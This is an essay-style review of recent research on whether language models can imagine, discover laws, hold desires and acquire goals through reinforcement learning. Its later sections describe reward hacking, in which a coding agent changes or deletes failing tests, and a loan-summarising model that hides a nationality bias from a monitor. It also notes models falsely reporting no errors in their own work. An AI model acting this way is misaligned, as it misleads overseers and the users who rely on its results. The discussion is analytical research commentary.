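In *The Illusion of What If*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) asked six models 220 open questions, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never caught on. These questions have no single right answer, so another model, GPT-5.4, judged whether each step in the explanation followed from the one before and whether the answer covered the important mechanisms. GPT-5.5 scored highest, with 64.62 out of 100, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.11.

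It is hard to tell how good a score of 64.62 is without scores for people, since a historian answering in a few paragraphs would leave gaps too. The types of mistake are more informative. The most common fault in weak answers was a missing link between cause and effect. Another was drifting back to the real world. For example, an answer might abolish smartphones and then have people order taxis through an app. This kind of mistake appeared in 14.5% of GPT-5.5's weak answers and over 38% of those from three other models. The judge's scores correlated at 0.83 with those of human raters, so the results aren't just an artefact of using a model as the judge.

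Physics makes that kind of drift easier to detect. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (Zhang, 2026) describes an imaginary world in which force produces speed, not acceleration. A block there moves at full speed the instant somebody pulls it and stops the instant they let go. The models were given 12 everyday observations but not the rule, and had to work out a set of rules, state them precisely and predict what would happen in new situations. A model that failed at any stage failed the whole trial.

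Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each made five attempts, and six of the 15 passed. This understates what the models could do, because GPT-5.5 got the physics right in all five attempts but failed three for repetitive or badly organised rules. Gemini's failures are more relevant to imagination, because in four of its five attempts it turned the observations back into ordinary physics.

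The models also passed six of 15 trials in a world based on Aristotle's physics, and none in a world where every measurable quantity loses 1% of its value each second. In that last world, they almost always predicted the direction of a change correctly, but often got the amount wrong because they calculated it with relations from real physics. So current models can reason within an imaginary world, but their knowledge of the real one keeps interfering. In each of the three worlds, when a trial contained an error, the model reviewed its own work and wrongly reported no errors at least two-thirds of the time.

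### Explanations that are not in the data

A language model can write a bedtime story that nobody has told before, just by combining a dragon, a dentist and a lighthouse. David Deutsch, a physicist at Oxford, argued in *Creative Blocks*, a 2012 essay for the magazine Aeon, that what distinguishes general intelligence is a more demanding ability, to create new explanations, and that no amount of data contains them.

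Deutsch gives the example of calendars. By the end of 1999, he had seen thousands on which the year began with "19" and none on which it began with "20". A system that only extended the pattern would have predicted "19" again. Deutsch expected "20" because he knew how people count years. The observations fitted both predictions equally well, so his explanation could not have come from them alone. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, Deutsch thinks that people guess explanations and then criticise them. He thinks programmers who try to get theories out of data by extrapolation are working on the wrong problem.

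Deutsch is right that data alone don't determine an explanation. For example, a network predicted planets' orbits almost perfectly without finding the law of gravity. But training on data might still produce a system that can guess and criticise. The calendar example can't show whether it has, because a language model's training data include how people count years, so the model would also predict "20". A proper test needs an explanation that isn't in the training data.

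Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built such a test in *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* They put a model in a simulated room with balls and boxes that it can push, throw and hold, and let it design simple instruments. In 14 of the 15 rooms, one physical law is different. They don't tell the model this or give it a task. The model passes only if it reports the altered law correctly and its experiments support everything it claims.

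GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 16.7% of runs, and the other 11 models never did. In one successful run, a red ball started moving while Astra was holding a blue one. Astra abandoned the collision test it had planned, investigated the red ball and found that something was driving it north, except for a while after any push or throw. Gemini 3.7 Flash saw much the same thing but continued with its plan.

In another room, a red ball and a blue ball changed colour when they collided. They might have swapped colours, or each might have flipped to the other colour. Astra then collided two red balls, which would both stay red if balls swapped colours and both turn blue if they flipped. They stayed red. Astra followed the procedure Deutsch describes on a small scale, choosing the experiment because the two guesses predicted different results.

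Success was still rare, even for Astra. When Yang and colleagues told it to look for an altered law and gave it a clue, its success rate rose to 28.6%, so noticing something odd was only part of the difficulty. Giving it 500 turns instead of 100 didn't help, because it stopped after about 40 either way. Claude Opus 5 named the correct law in 16.7% of runs, but none of its reports had adequate evidence for every claim. The judge was another language model, and Yang and colleagues don't report how often people would succeed.

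Criticism seems to be harder for the models than guessing. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) tested them on scientific data, some of it from altered versions of published laws, and found that they often failed to choose the best of the laws they had proposed. This result and the poor self-reviews in Zhang's experiment give some support to Sutton's claim that generative AI can't evaluate what it produces, but "can't" is too strong, given what Astra did with the two red balls.

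### A counterexample in geometry

In mathematics, other people can do the criticising. In 1946 Paul Erdős studied how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. The corners of a square with sides of length 1 give four such pairs. Slanting the square into a rhombus whose shorter diagonal also has length 1 gives five. Erdős conjectured that the greatest possible number of such pairs grows only slightly faster than the number of points.

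According to Zhang, OpenAI reported in May 2026 that one of its internal reasoning models had constructed a counterexample, and nine outside mathematicians helped verify it. This is stronger evidence of invention than any score from an automated judge, because the model can't have copied the construction from its training data if nobody had found one, and mathematicians can check it without knowing how the model works. After this result, it is hard to argue that language models only repeat what people have already written.

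Zhang objects that people supplied everything except the answer. Erdős posed the question, and mathematicians had already developed the concepts and the standard of proof. Zhang finds the same pattern throughout AI for science, in systems that run experiments, propose drugs or prove theorems, and knows of no AI that has gone from raw observations to a complete theory of its own. Deutsch could add that a counterexample can show that a conjecture is false without explaining why.

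Both points are fair, but they set a high standard. A mathematician who disproved Erdős's conjecture would also be answering his question with concepts she had learned from others, and nobody would call her uncreative. The objection shows that inventing a solution is different from inventing a framework, but most scientists spend their careers inventing solutions. It leaves open whether a machine has to choose its own problems.

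Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed a test of whether an AI can invent a scientific framework. The AI would receive everything people knew before 1911 and would have to produce general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Success would be very strong evidence that a machine can create an explanation that isn't in its data, but failure would show much less, because almost every physicist alive in 1911 would have failed too. The test would also be hard to run fairly, because the developers would have to train a capable model on far less text than they use now and keep all later physics out of that text.

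## Whether language models want anything

In Hassabis's test, the developers would choose the machine's problem, whereas Einstein chose to work on gravity because he wanted to understand it. Whether a language model could want anything depends on how such models behave and work, and on what a desire is. Different theories of desire imply different answers about the same machine.

In *What are large language models doing?*, Frankish (2024) sorts many theories of desire into shallow and deep ones. On a shallow theory, a desire is a pattern in how a system responds across many situations, somewhat like the trait of conscientiousness. On a deep theory, it is an internal state that represents a situation and helps cause the system's behavior. Other theories also require that the system learn from reward or have feelings.

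### Desire as a pattern of behaviour

The best-known shallow theory is interpretationism, which holds that a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if one can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it has them and is rational. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) take this definition from the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman.

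The philosopher Daniel Dennett described three ways to predict what a thing will do. The first uses physics, as with a thrown ball. The second relies on the thing's design, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at the set time. The third, which Dennett called the intentional stance, works out what it would be rational for the thing to do given certain beliefs and desires. Nobody can predict a chess program's next move from the currents in its circuits, but an opponent who assumes that it wants to capture a bishop may do quite well. Dennett thought that if the intentional stance gives good predictions that the other methods can't feasibly match, the program really does have those beliefs and desires. He even allowed that treating a thermostat as wanting something can be useful, though not as wanting anything about rooms or temperatures, because it can't tell those apart from other things.

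Frankish thinks the intentional stance is the only practical way to predict a chatbot's particular answers. He asked ChatGPT where the novelist Balzac married, and it named Berdychiv in Ukraine. When he asked whether Balzac had been in Rome on his wedding day, it said no. Anyone can predict that answer by assuming that ChatGPT understands the question and wants to give a suitable reply, but knowing only that engineers built it to converse isn't enough to predict it.

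Frankish still concludes that language models have few mental states and perform only one type of intentional action. He has support from Dennett's rule that we should attribute no richer mental states than we need to make predictions. We can predict the model's answers about Balzac just as well by assuming it wants to give suitable replies as by assuming it wants Frankish to learn about Balzac.

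In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald consider the rival view that a language model, like a library or a photocopier, passes on what people have written and wants nothing. They first defend this view against the objection that language models write new sentences. If a program changes "Shakespeare was born in 1564" to "Plato was born in 1564", the new sentence is false but meaningful, and its meaning still comes from the people who wrote the original text.

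The library view has more difficulty explaining new names for new things. Suppose a model draws an animal out of keyboard characters and calls it a "brindlewock". Nobody had used that word for that drawing, so the word can't have inherited its reference from human text. Its reference is easy to explain if the model intended the word as a name for the drawing. Under interpretationism, a system has an intention if attributing that intention to it explains its behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald claim only that the model has this intention if interpretationism is true. A defender of the library view could answer that the word refers to the drawing because the user takes it that way.

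Agents give an interpretationist more behaviour to explain. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) discusses Smallville, a simulated town where each inhabitant combined GPT-3.5 with a written record of its goals, memories and plans. One inhabitant had the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, which began as a sentence in a text file. It invited every resident, asked what activities they would like, and included their suggestions in its plans. Little besides the party connects these conversations. The paper concludes that every viable interpretationist theory implies that such agents have desires.

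Many of these theories also imply that much simpler machines have desires, so a language model that wants something in this sense could still be very little like a person. But even interpretationism requires a system's behaviour to be steady enough to predict before the system counts as having desires.

### What has to happen inside

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein look for both internal representations and stable dispositions to act. They consider the evidence for representations strong, partly because of the Othello network. But representing an outcome is different from wanting it. For example, a model that describes a burnt dinner presumably represents one without having any tendency to burn dinners.

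The evidence about action is less clear. Some of it comes from the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or refuses. If the other refuses, both get nothing. ChatGPT running GPT-3 tended to make higher offers as the proposer after it had played the responder. This suggests that it adjusted its behaviour to the other player's position, but the adjustment was small and the game very short. Goldstein and Levinstein find coding agents more striking, because these agents divide an objective into subgoals, write and test code, and try again when a plan fails.

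Goldstein and Levinstein also see three complications. An agent's goals come from the user's prompt, each session starts with no memory of the last, and the agent's behaviour depends on its initial training, later training, the developer's instructions and the user's instructions, with no clear order of priority among them. The first two seem less serious. A butler can want a dinner to go well because his employer asked for it, and a person with amnesia can still want to eat. The third is a better reason for doubt, because competing tendencies might not amount to wanting any one thing. Goldstein and Levinstein leave the question open.

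They expect the question of whether language models want anything to be easier to answer on a deep theory of desire than on a shallow one, because researchers can inspect everything that happens inside a language model. Researchers would need to find a representation of an outcome that steers the model towards that outcome in many different situations. A representation that did so only when the prompt used certain words would be a poor candidate for a desire.

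### Reward and feeling

The philosopher Timothy Schroeder thinks desire is essentially connected to reward, and he opposes the view that desires are dispositions to act, which he calls the "standard theory". Roughly, he thinks that to want something is to have a brain that treats it as a reward, meaning that representing it helps produce a signal from which the brain learns. On this account, a football fan wants her team to win because her brain responds to a win with that kind of signal, even if she never does anything to help the team.

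A language model with only its initial training fits this theory badly, because it learned from prediction errors, not rewards. Reinforcement learning does use a reward signal, but a separate program usually produces it, and the signal stops when training ends. So a deployed model would have tendencies shaped by rewards, but nothing that treats an outcome as a reward.

Requiring a reward signal during use might be too strict. If a drug stopped someone's brain from learning for an afternoon, she would presumably still want lunch. Schroeder could reply that her brain would still respond to lunch as a reward, even if it learned nothing from it. A language model would need some internal counterpart of that response, and past training with rewards doesn't show that it has one.

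The philosopher Patrick Butlin argues that reinforcement learning systems meet plausible conditions for a minimal kind of agency, and that those that use a model of their environment to search ahead may even act for reasons. His argument is more about agency than desire, but it makes MuZero a better candidate for having desires than a network that only continues text.

On the hedonic theory, desiring something means being disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to have happened. If machines can't be conscious, this theory implies that they can't want anything, however they behave. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini object that a person could act purely from duty, without expecting any pleasure, and still be moved by a desire to do right. They add that people who met an advanced alien species could plausibly know that the aliens had desires without knowing whether the aliens were conscious. These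 examples make it doubtful that every desire requires pleasure, but they don't show that a language model's goals matter to it in the way that a person's desires usually do.

Eric Schwitzgebel's account of belief suggests a middle position. He counts a system that behaves like a believer but has no experiences as a borderline case of belief, and one could say the same about desire. Jaeger would reject even borderline desire in a language model, because it has no life to maintain.

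### Whether the desires belong to a character

A novelist can write a convincing letter from a murderer without wanting to kill anybody. Murray Shanahan, an AI researcher, and his co-authors argued in 2023 that people should similarly think of chatbots as playing characters. In one of their examples, a chatbot playing twenty questions says it has thought of an object but may not have settled on one. If the user regenerates its final answer, it may name a different object that also fits its earlier replies. Likewise, a chatbot may write that it longs to see the sea without having any such longing.

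A prompt can easily change the character, which supports the objection. Goldstein and Levinstein consider this instability potentially the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires, and they suggest two replies. One is that each conversation produces a different agent. An agent asked to play chess wants to win and has no interest in poetry, while another conversation with the same model produces an agent that wants to write a good sonnet. This reply accepts that the desires belong to the character but denies that this makes them unreal. If assuming that the character wants to win is the best way to predict its moves, an interpretationist needs nothing more to conclude that it does want to win.

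The other reply is that the behaviour only looks unstable, and that the model is pursuing a single goal throughout, such as pleasing the user. This is hard to test, since almost any helpful answer could count as an attempt to please. A test would need a more specific prediction, for example that the model will abandon a correct answer when a user dislikes it.

Smolin and Wilder investigated whether a belief belongs to the underlying model or to one running instance of it. They let a model reason for a while, generated several continuations from that point, and compared the beliefs they inferred from each. The beliefs changed meaningfully as the model reasoned, so it can be useful to attribute them to the instance. This gives some support to the idea of one agent per conversation, though the experiment was about beliefs, not desires.

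Role-play also makes other experiments difficult to interpret. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, point out that researchers often get a model to deceive by putting it in a fictional situation that encourages deception. The model may be trying to make somebody believe something false, or it may have taken the story as an instruction to play a liar. The difference matters less when the model can take real actions, because an agent playing a thief could still move money out of a bank account it has access to.

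### Fitting choices to a single scale

Somebody with stable preferences should make choices that fit together. If she prefers tea to coffee and coffee to cocoa, she should prefer tea to cocoa. Real choices vary from one occasion to the next, so researchers usually ask about each pair many times and look for a single scale, called utility, that accounts for how often each option wins. On a logistic scale, the probability of choosing A over B is

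P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u_A − u_B))),

where u_A and u_B are the utilities of the two options. Only the gap between them matters.

Suppose a model has to say what a town should build. It chooses a library over a park 80% of the time, or with odds of 4 to 1, and the park over a car park 80% of the time. If its preferences fit a single scale, on which adding gaps multiplies the odds, it should choose the library over the car park with odds of 16 to 1, or about 94% of the time. If it chose the library only about half the time, no single scale could fit all three results. If it usually chose the car park, its preferences would be circular.

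Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, applied this kind of test to 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked the models which of two they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked about each chosen pair in both orders and combined the results. Their scale assumes that an option's utility varies around an average according to a normal curve:

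P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ).

Here μ is an option's average utility, σ² is its variance, and Φ converts the result into a probability. If all the variances are equal, this predicts that the library will beat the car park about 95% of the time, almost the same as the logistic scale predicts.

Larger models had more coherent preferences. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled sets of three outcomes produced circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A, whereas random preferences would be circular in a quarter of them. The larger models also treated gambles more consistently, valuing a 50% chance of each of two outcomes at close to the average of their utilities. And they tended to value a situation according to what it was likely to lead to. This effect disappeared when the researchers replaced realistic probabilities with unrealistic ones.

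Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire, to see whether the scale predicted anything beyond choices between "A" and "B". The largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. A linear probe could also predict utilities from the models' activations, though that alone doesn't show that the models use those utilities to choose.

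This is good evidence that the answers weren't arbitrary. But the main measure of fit is less demanding than the library example suggests. It counts a prediction as correct if the model more often chooses the option the scale ranks higher, so a model that chose the library over the car park 55% of the time would count as fitting a prediction of 94%. Combining the two orders of the options also hides one kind of inconsistency, because a model that always picked the first option would appear indifferent.

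Another limitation is the number of questions this method requires. With 500 outcomes there are 124,750 pairs, so Mazeika and colleagues asked only about those they expected to be most informative. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) used the same kind of scale with only 144 scenarios, so it could ask about all 10,296 pairs, ten times each. Asking about every pair removes any doubt about which ones to choose, but it doesn't settle what a coherent scale means.

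The method can find a coherent scale of preferences without showing whether they belong to the model, to its usual character or to somebody it is imitating. To compare the models' politics with those of real people, Mazeika and colleagues had Llama 3.3 simulate individual American politicians and worked out utilities for each of them. Nobody would conclude from this that Llama 3.3 wanted what each politician wants.

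### Asking in a different form

*Utility Engineering* reported that GPT-4o seemed to value one Japanese life as much as about ten American lives. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that the form of the question had produced this result. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives in the same 11 countries. On a four-point scale that forced it to favour one side, it again favoured some countries over others. When they added a fifth option, "No preference", GPT-4o chose it for every pair.

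In a broader test, they gave five leading models 180 questions from international opinion surveys and changed only the presentation, either reversing the order of the possible answers or asking for an answer's number instead of its text. These changes often shifted the models' answers by more than the typical difference between people's answers in different countries.

The models' judgements in a simulated hiring task also changed. Khan and colleagues rewrote job applicants' cover letters to express opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism, and asked the models to rate them. Asking for reasons before the rating made a significant difference for three of the six pairs of values. So did telling the model that it was a hiring manager, an applicant or a career coach. The researchers chose roles that they thought shouldn't affect a judgement of a letter's quality, though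 a manager and an applicant might reasonably look for different things.

The results weaken the claim that a forced choice reveals what a model deeply values. They don't prove that GPT-4o values all lives equally, because its later training may have taught it to give that answer whenever it can. Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that the model might deny a preference if asked directly. Forcing it to choose may reveal a real preference or only produce an arbitrary answer. A more informative test would be whether the ranking affects what the model does during a long task, such as distributing a limited supply of medicine.

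People's answers also depend on how a question is presented, so some instability is compatible with having desires. We should test whether a language model's preferences are stable enough to predict what it will do in a new situation, not whether it always gives the same answer.

### Beliefs that predict decisions

Smolin and Wilder applied that standard to beliefs in September 2026. They gave language models 500 cases for each of three questions: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment will produce the higher result. They used 16 prompts for each case. Some asked for a probability and others for a decision, such as whether to test the patient.

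They then tried to explain all the answers about a case with a single number, z, the model's degree of belief. For a yes-or-no decision, they assumed that

log-odds of "yes" = a + b × (log-odds of z),

where a and b depend on the prompt. If this is right, the answers to some prompts should reveal z well enough to predict the answers to the others.

For the most capable models, the predictions had a concordance index of 0.8 to 0.95, meaning that they usually ranked cases in the right order, where guessing would score 0.5. The predictions were much worse for less capable models. Adding a second hidden number didn't noticeably improve the predictions, so one degree of belief was enough.

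The researchers also described the same decision in different ways. For example, a doctor might be told to test a patient whenever the chance of disease is above one third, or told that missing a case is twice as bad as an unnecessary test, and a gambler might be offered a bet at 2-to-1 odds. In all three cases the right answer is yes if the chance is above one third, so a model that thinks it is 40% should say yes each time. The most capable models were fairly consistent across such descriptions, and the formula's predictions stayed accurate even for a type of description the researchers hadn't used to fit it.

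This is stronger evidence of coherence than most earlier work provides, and the improvement with capability suggests that some of the instability Khan and colleagues found may be specific to older models. But the prompts often stated what the model should care about, such as how bad it is to miss a case. The results therefore show that a model can act sensibly on its beliefs when given a goal, but not what it would try to achieve without one.

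### Trying and being able

A model that fails at a task may lack the ability, or it may have the ability and not use it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by estimating how well a model could do if it used all its relevant skills:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result within its abilities − random result).

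A score of 1 means the model made full use of its abilities, and 0 means it did no better than chance.

In one task, the model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. It can measure each block any number of times, but the measurements are inaccurate, so it needs several. Suppose two random blocks would make a tower of 15 cm on average. A separate test of the model's measuring suggests it could average 18 cm, but its towers average 17 cm. Its goal-directedness is then (17 − 15) / (18 − 15), or about 0.67. A model that is bad at measuring could still score 1 if its towers were as tall as its measuring ability allowed.

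Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in early 2025. Some tasks involved dividing blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, sometimes with interruptions from random errors and irrelevant Wikipedia passages. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness, often because they took too few measurements. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Prompts meant to motivate the models helped only a little, and models that scored well on one task tended to score well on the others.

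That consistency suggests the score measures something real about a model, but it is less certain that this is motivation. Remembering to measure carefully during a larger job may itself be a skill, one that can't be detected by testing measurement alone. The researchers also left out reasoning models, which kept inventing the environment's responses, so the results are weak evidence about the agents of 2026.

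The score also covers only goals that someone has assigned. A high score shows that a model uses all its abilities to pursue an assigned goal, but not that it would pursue the goal without the assignment. Similarly, a gardener may weed a garden carefully only because it is his job, while a man who loves his garden may be too lazy to weed it.

### Aims that nobody requested

In 2026, deployed agents pursued aims that nobody had asked for. This weakens the objection that we shouldn't attribute desires to agents because their goals merely repeat the user's instructions. If an agent keeps working towards something that appears in no instruction, the prompt can't fully explain its goal.

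An aim that nobody requested may still come from training. A coding model that received rewards whenever a program passed its tests might learn to pass them by any available means, including changing the tests, even though its developers wanted working programs. The model wouldn't need to have invented a purpose for itself.

An aim that came from training can still be a desire, just as a squirrel's desire for nuts came from evolution. At least on a shallow theory, it matters more whether the agent pursues the aim or just repeats a habit. Smith and colleagues give the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed to go out, then plays in the garden. The dog may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may have learned only that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining in the same way when the owner is clearly sceptical, habit is the better explanation.

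Smith and colleagues discuss a similar case with a language model that summarised loan applications. Its training rewarded it for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality. The model learned to describe the other applicants more critically, which the monitor did not penalise. It might have planned to hide its reasons, but they think it more likely that it had acquired a reflex. To find out, researchers would have to change the situation, for instance so that critical language no longer worked, and see whether the model found another way to favour the same applicants.

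An agent that repeatedly found new ways to reach an aim nobody had asked it to pursue would have a persistent goal, and an interpretationist would count that as a desire. Someone who thinks desire requires an internal reward response, or pleasure, would want evidence that no record of the agent's actions could provide.

### One action, several explanations

Smith and colleagues describe belief, desire and action as a triangle in which knowing two corners helps predict the third. If a woman wants to stay dry and believes it will rain, she will probably take an umbrella. If she takes the umbrella and wants to stay dry, she probably expects rain. But an observer who knows only that she took it can't tell whether she expects rain or is returning it to a friend.

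Observers can usually make a good guess at what an animal wants. A fox that digs near a rabbit hole probably wants food, so observers can infer from its digging what it believes about rabbits. Language models have no known set of basic motives that would allow a similar guess. "Reduce the training error" is an obvious candidate, but Smith and colleagues compare it to "maximise the number of descendants", which describes what selection favoured in animals, not what a fox wants. Because a model's beliefs and desires are both uncertain, many combinations of them may fit the same behaviour.

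Suppose a chatbot tells a user that a restaurant closes at nine, when it closes at ten. It may want to help but have the wrong time, or it may know the right time and want to keep the user away. If a person had said this, his going to the restaurant at half past nine would suggest that he knew it was still open. A chatbot only produces text, so there is no separate action to check its statement against. Asking it what it believes or wants only produces more text, which could be explained in the same two ways.

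Measuring a model's beliefs separately would help identify honest mistakes. If Smolin and Wilder's method showed from the model's other answers that it expected the restaurant to be open until ten, an honest mistake would be less likely. But the method relies on those answers reflecting a belief, and the estimate could be wrong if the model consistently concealed its beliefs.

An agent with tools provides better evidence, because its actions can contradict what it says. A coding agent may write that it wants the program to work and then delete a test that the program fails. Researchers could vary whether deleting the test would raise the agent's score, and whether anyone was likely to notice, to see which outcome it pursues. They would still have to rule out that the agent had recognised the experiment and was behaving as it thought they expected.

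## Whether goals and imagination can be built on a language model

If a coding agent has learned to make its tests pass by any available means, it probably learned this after its initial training, when it was rewarded for passing tests. Developers could try to give language models other goals in the same way, by training a network first to predict text and then to succeed at tasks. The large laboratories already do this, and Patel defended the approach when he interviewed Sutton.

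He argued that a network that has learned to imitate people starts with reasonable ways of approaching a problem, so it gets the answer right some of the time. Reinforcement learning can then build on those successes. Patel thought that people who favour language models would agree with Sutton that most computing power will eventually go into learning from experience. They disagree with him about where to start.

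### How a reward changes a language model

Patel's "some of the time" matters because a reward can only strengthen something that the model does at least occasionally. In a widely used method that the Chinese company DeepSeek published in 2024, the model writes several answers to the same problem, and a program checks each one and gives it a reward. An algorithm then calculates each answer's advantage, which says how much better or worse it did than the others:

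Aᵢ = (rᵢ − m) / s,

where rᵢ is the answer's reward, m is the average reward in the group, and s is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards vary. If the advantage is positive, the algorithm adjusts the weights to make the tokens in that answer more likely. If it is negative, the algorithm makes them less likely.

Suppose a model tries four times to count the positive whole numbers that divide 36 exactly, and answers 8, 9, 10 and 12. The correct answer is 9, so the rewards are 0, 1, 0 and 0. Their average is 0.25 and their standard deviation is 0.433. The correct answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong answer has an advantage of (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. The model becomes more likely to repeat the reasoning that led to 9. If three of the four answers had been correct, each would have had an advantage of only +0.58, so a correct answer changes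 the model more when correct answers are rare.

If all four answers are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing. A model that solves a problem 10% of the time has about a 34% chance of at least one success in four attempts, but a model that succeeds once in a million attempts has a chance of only about four in a million. A network with random weights would write gibberish and might never get a reward, so training it by imitation first avoids an impractically long search.

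*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports a clear example. DeepSeek applied this method to a model that had received only its initial training, without first showing it worked solutions. The model's success rate on a difficult American school mathematics competition rose from about 16% to over 70%.

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a similar change on ARC-AGI-1, the set of visual puzzles that Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns one grid into the other. Language models with only their initial training still did badly at these puzzles in 2026, despite being far larger than before. The first language models to make real progress were o1 and o3, which OpenAI had trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering.

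These results support Patel on the practical question. Reinforcement learning can train a text predictor to solve problems it used to fail, without a separate network designed from scratch.

### What the model learns to aim at

The result is a goal in a limited sense, because the algorithm reinforces whatever behavior led to the reward. If the checker tests only the final number, a model that gets 9 by a lucky mistake receives the same reward as one that lists all the divisors. With enough varied problems, training should favor sound reasoning because it produces the right answer more often. But if some other method reliably passes the check, the model can learn that instead.

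In November 2026 the blogger thezvi complained in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was very good at pursuing what an AI grader would rate highly, which might not be what the user wanted. His evidence was mostly other people's impressions, and some of those people liked the model, especially for mathematics. Impressions can't establish how the problem arose, but it is the sort of problem to expect when training rewards a grader's approval.

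The need for a checker also affects which goals developers can add. According to the *ARC-AGI-3* paper, reasoning models can automate work in any field where the underlying model knows enough and a checker can give exact feedback on whether it succeeded. The foundation expects companies to add fields one by one, starting with those where collecting knowledge and building checkers will pay for itself. It says human reasoning, by contrast, isn't bound by knowledge of a field. This overstates what people can do, since even a brilliant lawyer can't diagnose a rash without learning some medicine. But the lawyer can start learning medicine without anyone building a checker first.

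### The bitter lesson

Sutton replied to Patel by pointing to the history of AI. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, he had argued that researchers keep building human knowledge into their systems, and that general methods that make better use of computing power keep outperforming those systems. Researchers once called search and learning "weak methods" because they relied on general principles, and called systems full of human knowledge "strong", but the weak methods did better.

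Many people cite the essay as a reason to make language models bigger. Sutton told Patel that language models do use enormous amounts of computing power, but that they are also a way of putting in human knowledge, and the supply of text is limited. He expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them. He conceded that starting with human knowledge and adding a scalable method later isn't necessarily a mistake, but said that in practice "it has always turned out to be bad". He tentatively suggested that this is because people become psychologically committed to the human knowledge.

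Go best supports Sutton's view. DeepMind's AlphaGo learned from human games before it played against itself. AlphaZero trained without human games and became the stronger player. The puzzle competitions that the ARC Prize Foundation describes partly follow the same pattern. The 2020 winner solved about 20% of the puzzles by searching through combinations of handwritten operations, and its approach set the style for the next three years. In 2024, neural networks that kept training during the test reached 53.5%. Deep learning and then language models outperformed the handwritten approach, but neither is an agent that learned everything from its own experience.

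Most of the methods that lost in Sutton's history were rules that programmers wrote and maintained. A language model also gets its knowledge from people, but a general learning algorithm extracts it from text, and further training can revise any of it. AlphaGo is a closer comparison because it learned from human examples. But Go has exact rules, and a computer can easily play millions of games without hurting anybody. AlphaZero's success is good evidence that human examples become unnecessary when experience is that easy and safe to get, but it is much weaker evidence about medicine, where each mistake could harm a patient.

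Even if Sutton's pattern holds, language models could reach general intelligence before a better method overtakes them, just as AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players in 2016, before AlphaZero existed. Transformer similarly says that language models may get there before any of the alternatives are ready. Sutton called the bitter lesson an observation about 70 years of history that need not apply to the next 70. The lesson is a good reason to work on learning from experience, but it doesn't show that a system that begins with text can't learn that way.

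### Exercises that a model sets for itself

In the training described so far, people choose the problems. But a child who has learned to climb a low wall usually looks for a higher one without being told to. The machine equivalent, which researchers call intrinsic motivation, is a training signal that rewards curiosity, surprise or learning progress. Sutton wants his agent to have it, and engineers can also add it to a language model.

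*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) had small language models invent their own programming exercises. Some exercises gave a program and an input and asked for the output. Others gave a program and its output and asked for an input that would produce it. A third kind gave several inputs and outputs and asked for the program. Each model then tried to solve its own exercises, and a computer checked the answers by running the code.

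The model got one reward for solving exercises and another for inventing useful ones. The reward for inventing an exercise was 1 − p, where p was the model's average success rate on it, except that the model got nothing for an exercise it never solved. The reward was therefore 0.75 for an exercise it solved in two of eight attempts, but only 0.125 for one it solved in seven. This pushed the model towards exercises that were hard but not impossible. The exercises could also get harder as the model improved, because it got no reward for inventing ones it had mastered.

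The models improved at standard tests of both programming and mathematics, though they had practised only on code. This is good evidence that a language model can set goals for its own practice and learn from them. But the models invented only the individual exercises. Zhao and colleagues chose the types of exercise and the rule that determined which ones earned a reward.

This method also depends on a quick and reliable checker, which the computer provides for code. A model that invented history exercises would need some way to tell a good answer from a mistake stated confidently. The model also chooses exercises based only on what it can nearly do. Whether anyone needs the result doesn't affect the choice, though it matters when the goal is something other than practice.

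### Learning after deployment

Sutton's other objection was that language models stop learning once people start to use them. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) tested a way round this. A small Qwen model read a new passage and wrote notes on its implications, and training on those notes then updated the model's weights. Reinforcement learning rewarded notes that helped the updated model answer questions about the passage without rereading it.

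After this training, the model answered 47.0% of the questions correctly, compared with 33.5% when it trained on the passage as written. So a language model can learn to teach itself by writing its own training material. But when the researchers gave it many passages one after another, it gradually forgot the earlier ones, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

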